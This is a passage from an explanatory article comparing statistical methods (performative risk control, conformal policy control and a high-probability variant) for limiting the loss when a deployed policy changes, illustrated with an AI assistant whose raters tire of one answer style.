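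Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the bank deploys has an expected loss of at most α in the population that threshold produces. The method achieves this by dividing δ among the largest possible number of stages. The final threshold also has an expected loss of at least α − Δα, where the bank chooses Δα, which limits how conservative that threshold can be. The proof requires the loss to change continuously with the threshold and never increase as the threshold rises. If there are too few cases per stage to meet the bank's requirements, the method keeps the safe threshold.

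This guarantee can cover a rater whose verdicts change. The rule for calculating the loss is fixed, but the whole distribution of inputs and labels may depend on the threshold, so the same input may receive a different label at a different threshold. If the labels are a person's verdicts, the guarantee still holds when those verdicts change as the person tires, as long as τ is large enough.

The method is difficult to apply to the assistant for two reasons. First, to calculate the loss at an untried setting, the company needs to know how a rater would have judged the answer from that setting, but the baseline log contains only one style's rating for each question. Second, the assistant has no style with zero loss, although it could refer every question to a human expert. The same kind of allowance would still have stopped the first stage. If the loss is 1 minus the rating and the tolerance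 is the baseline's loss of 0.475, the 15% policy has a predicted loss of 0.465. Adding an allowance of 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 brings the total to 0.485, which exceeds the tolerance.

### A simulated test with credit applicants

Li and colleagues tested their method on a public credit-scoring dataset, sampling equal numbers of applicants who did and did not fall seriously behind. In the simulation, applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 if this would get them accepted automatically. The tolerance was 0.3, each stage had 2,000 cases, and δ was 0.1.

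The sensitivity in this simulation was at most 1.38. The method kept the loss within the tolerance for values of τ at or above the sensitivity, as the theorem predicts, and also for some smaller values, including 0.5. Larger values of τ led to smaller steps and more stages.

This experiment tests only part of what the theorem allows. The applicants' features changed but their labels did not, so it does not cover cases like a rater who judges the same answer differently. The researchers also knew the rule by which applicants responded and could check the sensitivity by experiment. A real bank would have to choose τ from its knowledge of applicants, and it would never observe whether people it refused would have repaid.

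A second version of the method limits the average of the worst 10% of losses, which could help when harm falls on a small group of users. This stricter limit needs a larger allowance. The sensitivity in that test was at most 0.205, but τ had to be at least ten times as large. Li and colleagues used 10,000 cases per stage.

### Limiting a new policy with a safe policy's data

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a policy whose expected loss is known to be within the tolerance. They use its data to decide how far an optimised but untested policy may depart from it. For a safe policy π₀ and an optimised policy π₁, the policy they deploy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

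the smaller of π₁(a | s) and β · π₀(a | s).

At a very low β, this policy matches the safe one, and at a high β it matches the optimised one. Suppose π₀ is the assistant's baseline and π₁ uses style A for 1% of answers. A β of 0.04 gives style A in 25% of answers, a β of about 0.076 gives 15%, and any β above 1.32 gives 1%. The system can produce replies in these proportions by drawing from either policy and rejecting some draws at random.

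To choose β, the method weights the logged losses to match each possible policy, then adds an imaginary next case with the worst possible loss to make the estimate more cautious. It searches from the safe end towards the optimised policy and stops before the first β whose weighted loss exceeds the tolerance.

Searching in this order takes into account the extra risk of testing many candidates on the same log. The method can also run over many rounds, with weights that account for every policy that has contributed data.

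The guarantee is that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one case in the data were different. This limits the loss on average over the data the safe policy might have produced. It does not limit how often a deployment exceeds the tolerance. With α = 0.10, for example, nine deployments in ten could have a loss of 0.05 and the tenth a loss of 0.55. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too slow to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

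They state in a footnote that if the environment is stationary, the only difference between past and future is the change in the agent's choices. The guarantee therefore requires the loss for a given input and action to stay the same, so it does not cover a changed rater.

In the assistant example, suppose the company again treats 1 minus the rating as the loss and tolerates a loss of at most 0.48. As β rises, the weighted loss falls from 0.475 to about 0.451, so the search runs to the end and approves the 1% policy. After the raters respond, the loss is about 0.498, which is above the limit.

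### What the experiments with conformal control tested

Prinster and colleagues ran three main experiments. In the first, which involved no changing policy, they filtered the claims in medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Their method for choosing the filter kept the share of false claims within the target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did.

In the second experiment, a learner chose which records from three datasets to add to its training data, while trying to avoid those the researchers had marked as infeasible. The method kept infeasible choices to the target of 20%. In the third experiment, a small language model proposed improvements to sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Moderate control gave slightly better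 final results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

In all three experiments, a fixed rule determined the loss. Whether a sequence is infeasible does not depend on which model proposes it or how many similar ones that model has proposed before. The experiments therefore test whether the method handles changes in which actions are chosen, but not whether it handles losses that respond to those choices.

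### From average loss to high probability

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average loss with a limit on the probability that the selected policy exceeds the tolerance. At each round, the learner updates its policy and tests a fixed number of versions, some more cautious than others. It deploys one that passes, or returns to a known safe policy if none does.

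Guo and colleagues estimate the loss of every version and add the same safety margin to each estimate. The margin has to cover the largest underestimate among all the versions so that the learner can choose any version that passes. To set the margin, they multiply each case's contribution to the error by a random number from a normal distribution, record the largest resulting error across the versions, and repeat. At δ = 0.1, they use the value that 90% of the recorded errors do not exceed.

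Guo and colleagues also improve the approximation of the weights. If the recorded cases were shuffled among the rounds, some orders would be more probable than others, given the policy that ran in each round. A case's weight is the probability that it comes last, in the position of the new policy. The number of orders is enormous, so they approximate the weights using a table with a row for each policy and a column for each case. Each entry starts as the probability that the policy would have taken the action recorded in that case. They then repeatedly rescale the rows and columns until each adds up to 1.

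The guarantee is *asymptotic*, which means that the chance of exceeding the tolerance is at most δ in the limit as the data grow. It applies to each round separately. If failures in different rounds were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one failure over ten rounds would be 65%. The proof also requires the policies to stabilize over time and every policy to give every action some minimum probability.

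In 500 runs each of a breast cancer diagnosis task and a stock investment task, the method kept the loss within the tolerance at least as often as intended. It also did so in 200 runs of a test in which a language model answers or declines safety questions. The sequence of models in that test was fixed in advance, independently of the data. In 1,000 random splits of the medical data, the method met the target for false claims with high probability, while the method that controls only the average did not.

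Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of inputs and the distribution of losses for a given input and action stay the same. The loss probabilities then cancel from the weights, as the reward terms did in the original certificate. Their stronger guarantee therefore doesn't cover a changed rater either, though it does make the estimate of past raters' judgements more reliable.

| Method | What may respond to the policy | Can it cover a changed rater? | What it guarantees |
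|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining (Mandal and colleagues) | Rewards and transitions | Yes, within the sensitivity limit | Convergence to a stable policy |
| Search for the optimum (Chen and Huang) | Rewards and transitions | Yes, if the response is also smooth | A nearly optimal policy for rating plus bonus |
| Performative risk control (Li and colleagues) | Inputs and their labels | Yes, if τ is large enough | Loss within α at every stage, with probability 1 − δ |
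| Conformal policy control (Prinster and colleagues) | Only the choice of actions | No | Average loss close to or below α |
| High-probability version (Guo and colleagues) | Only the choice of actions | No | Loss within α at each round, with probability approaching at least 1 − δ |

A method repeated at every stage can still rely on old data. The two conformal methods, for example, reuse data from earlier rounds. If the company combined 20,000 ratings from before its first stage with 20,000 from after it, style B would average about 0.539, although current raters give it 0.53. Li and colleagues use only cases from the latest deployment, which requires more data but measures the current response.

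### Waiting for the response

Each stage has to last long enough for most of the raters' response to appear. Suppose that after the company reduces A to 15%, the raters' scores for each style move half of the remaining distance to their new level each week. The average starts at 0.535 and falls to 0.528 after one week, which still looks like an improvement. After two weeks it is about 0.5245, just below the baseline, and it eventually settles at 0.521. A company that starts a new stage every week would approve the second stage because of a temporary gain.

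Chen and Huang mention work by Rank and colleagues (2024) in which the environment adjusts gradually and the learner delays some of its retraining. A company using real raters doesn't know in advance how quickly they will adjust. It could keep the policy fixed until the ratings of each style stop changing, but a slow change might be too small to notice from week to week. Google's studies of ads blindness needed about three months.

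If raters share a common standard, each stage must also cover the whole rater pool or use a separate one. Otherwise, it is subject to the same interference as a small A/B test.

### Being able to go back

The company can measure a response only by letting it happen, so it has to accept some harm during each stage. The first stage lowers the assistant's average rating by 0.004, which most companies would tolerate. But if a few users followed dangerous medical advice, the average rating might hardly change, and returning to the old policy would not undo the injuries. A tolerance on the average is suitable only where no individual loss is too serious to risk.

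Returning to the baseline policy must also restore the old conditions. Suppose the raters continue to score A at 0.47 and B at 0.53 after the company returns to its 25% policy. The baseline then averages 0.25 × 0.47 + 0.75 × 0.53 = 0.515, which is below the 0.525 that made it a safe choice.

Li and colleagues use a fallback policy that has no loss for any applicant, so it stays safe however the applicants have changed. Prinster and colleagues and Guo and colleagues each use one whose loss is within the tolerance under fixed conditions. If an earlier stage has changed the raters, its loss may exceed the tolerance too.

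### Choosing a measure the policy can't influence

If exposure to style B made raters like it more instead of tiring them, each stage would make the next one look better, and the company would continue until it reached the all-B policy. Comparing every stage with the original 0.525 would not reveal the problem, because the recorded average would be higher.

The company therefore needs an outcome measure that the policy does not influence, such as the share of answers with factual errors. People who do not use the assistant could check a sample of its answers against reliable sources. If they apply the same standard throughout, an answer has the same chance of counting as wrong whichever policy produced it. The conformal methods could then control the error rate even while the ratings changed, as long as people kept asking the same kinds of question.

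Suppose 85% of A answers and 70% of B answers are correct, as in the earlier example. The baseline gets about 26% of answers wrong, and the 15% policy about 28%. If the company tolerated an error rate of up to 27% and checked enough answers, it could lower the share of style A to about 20% before it had to stop, however much its raters had come to like style B.
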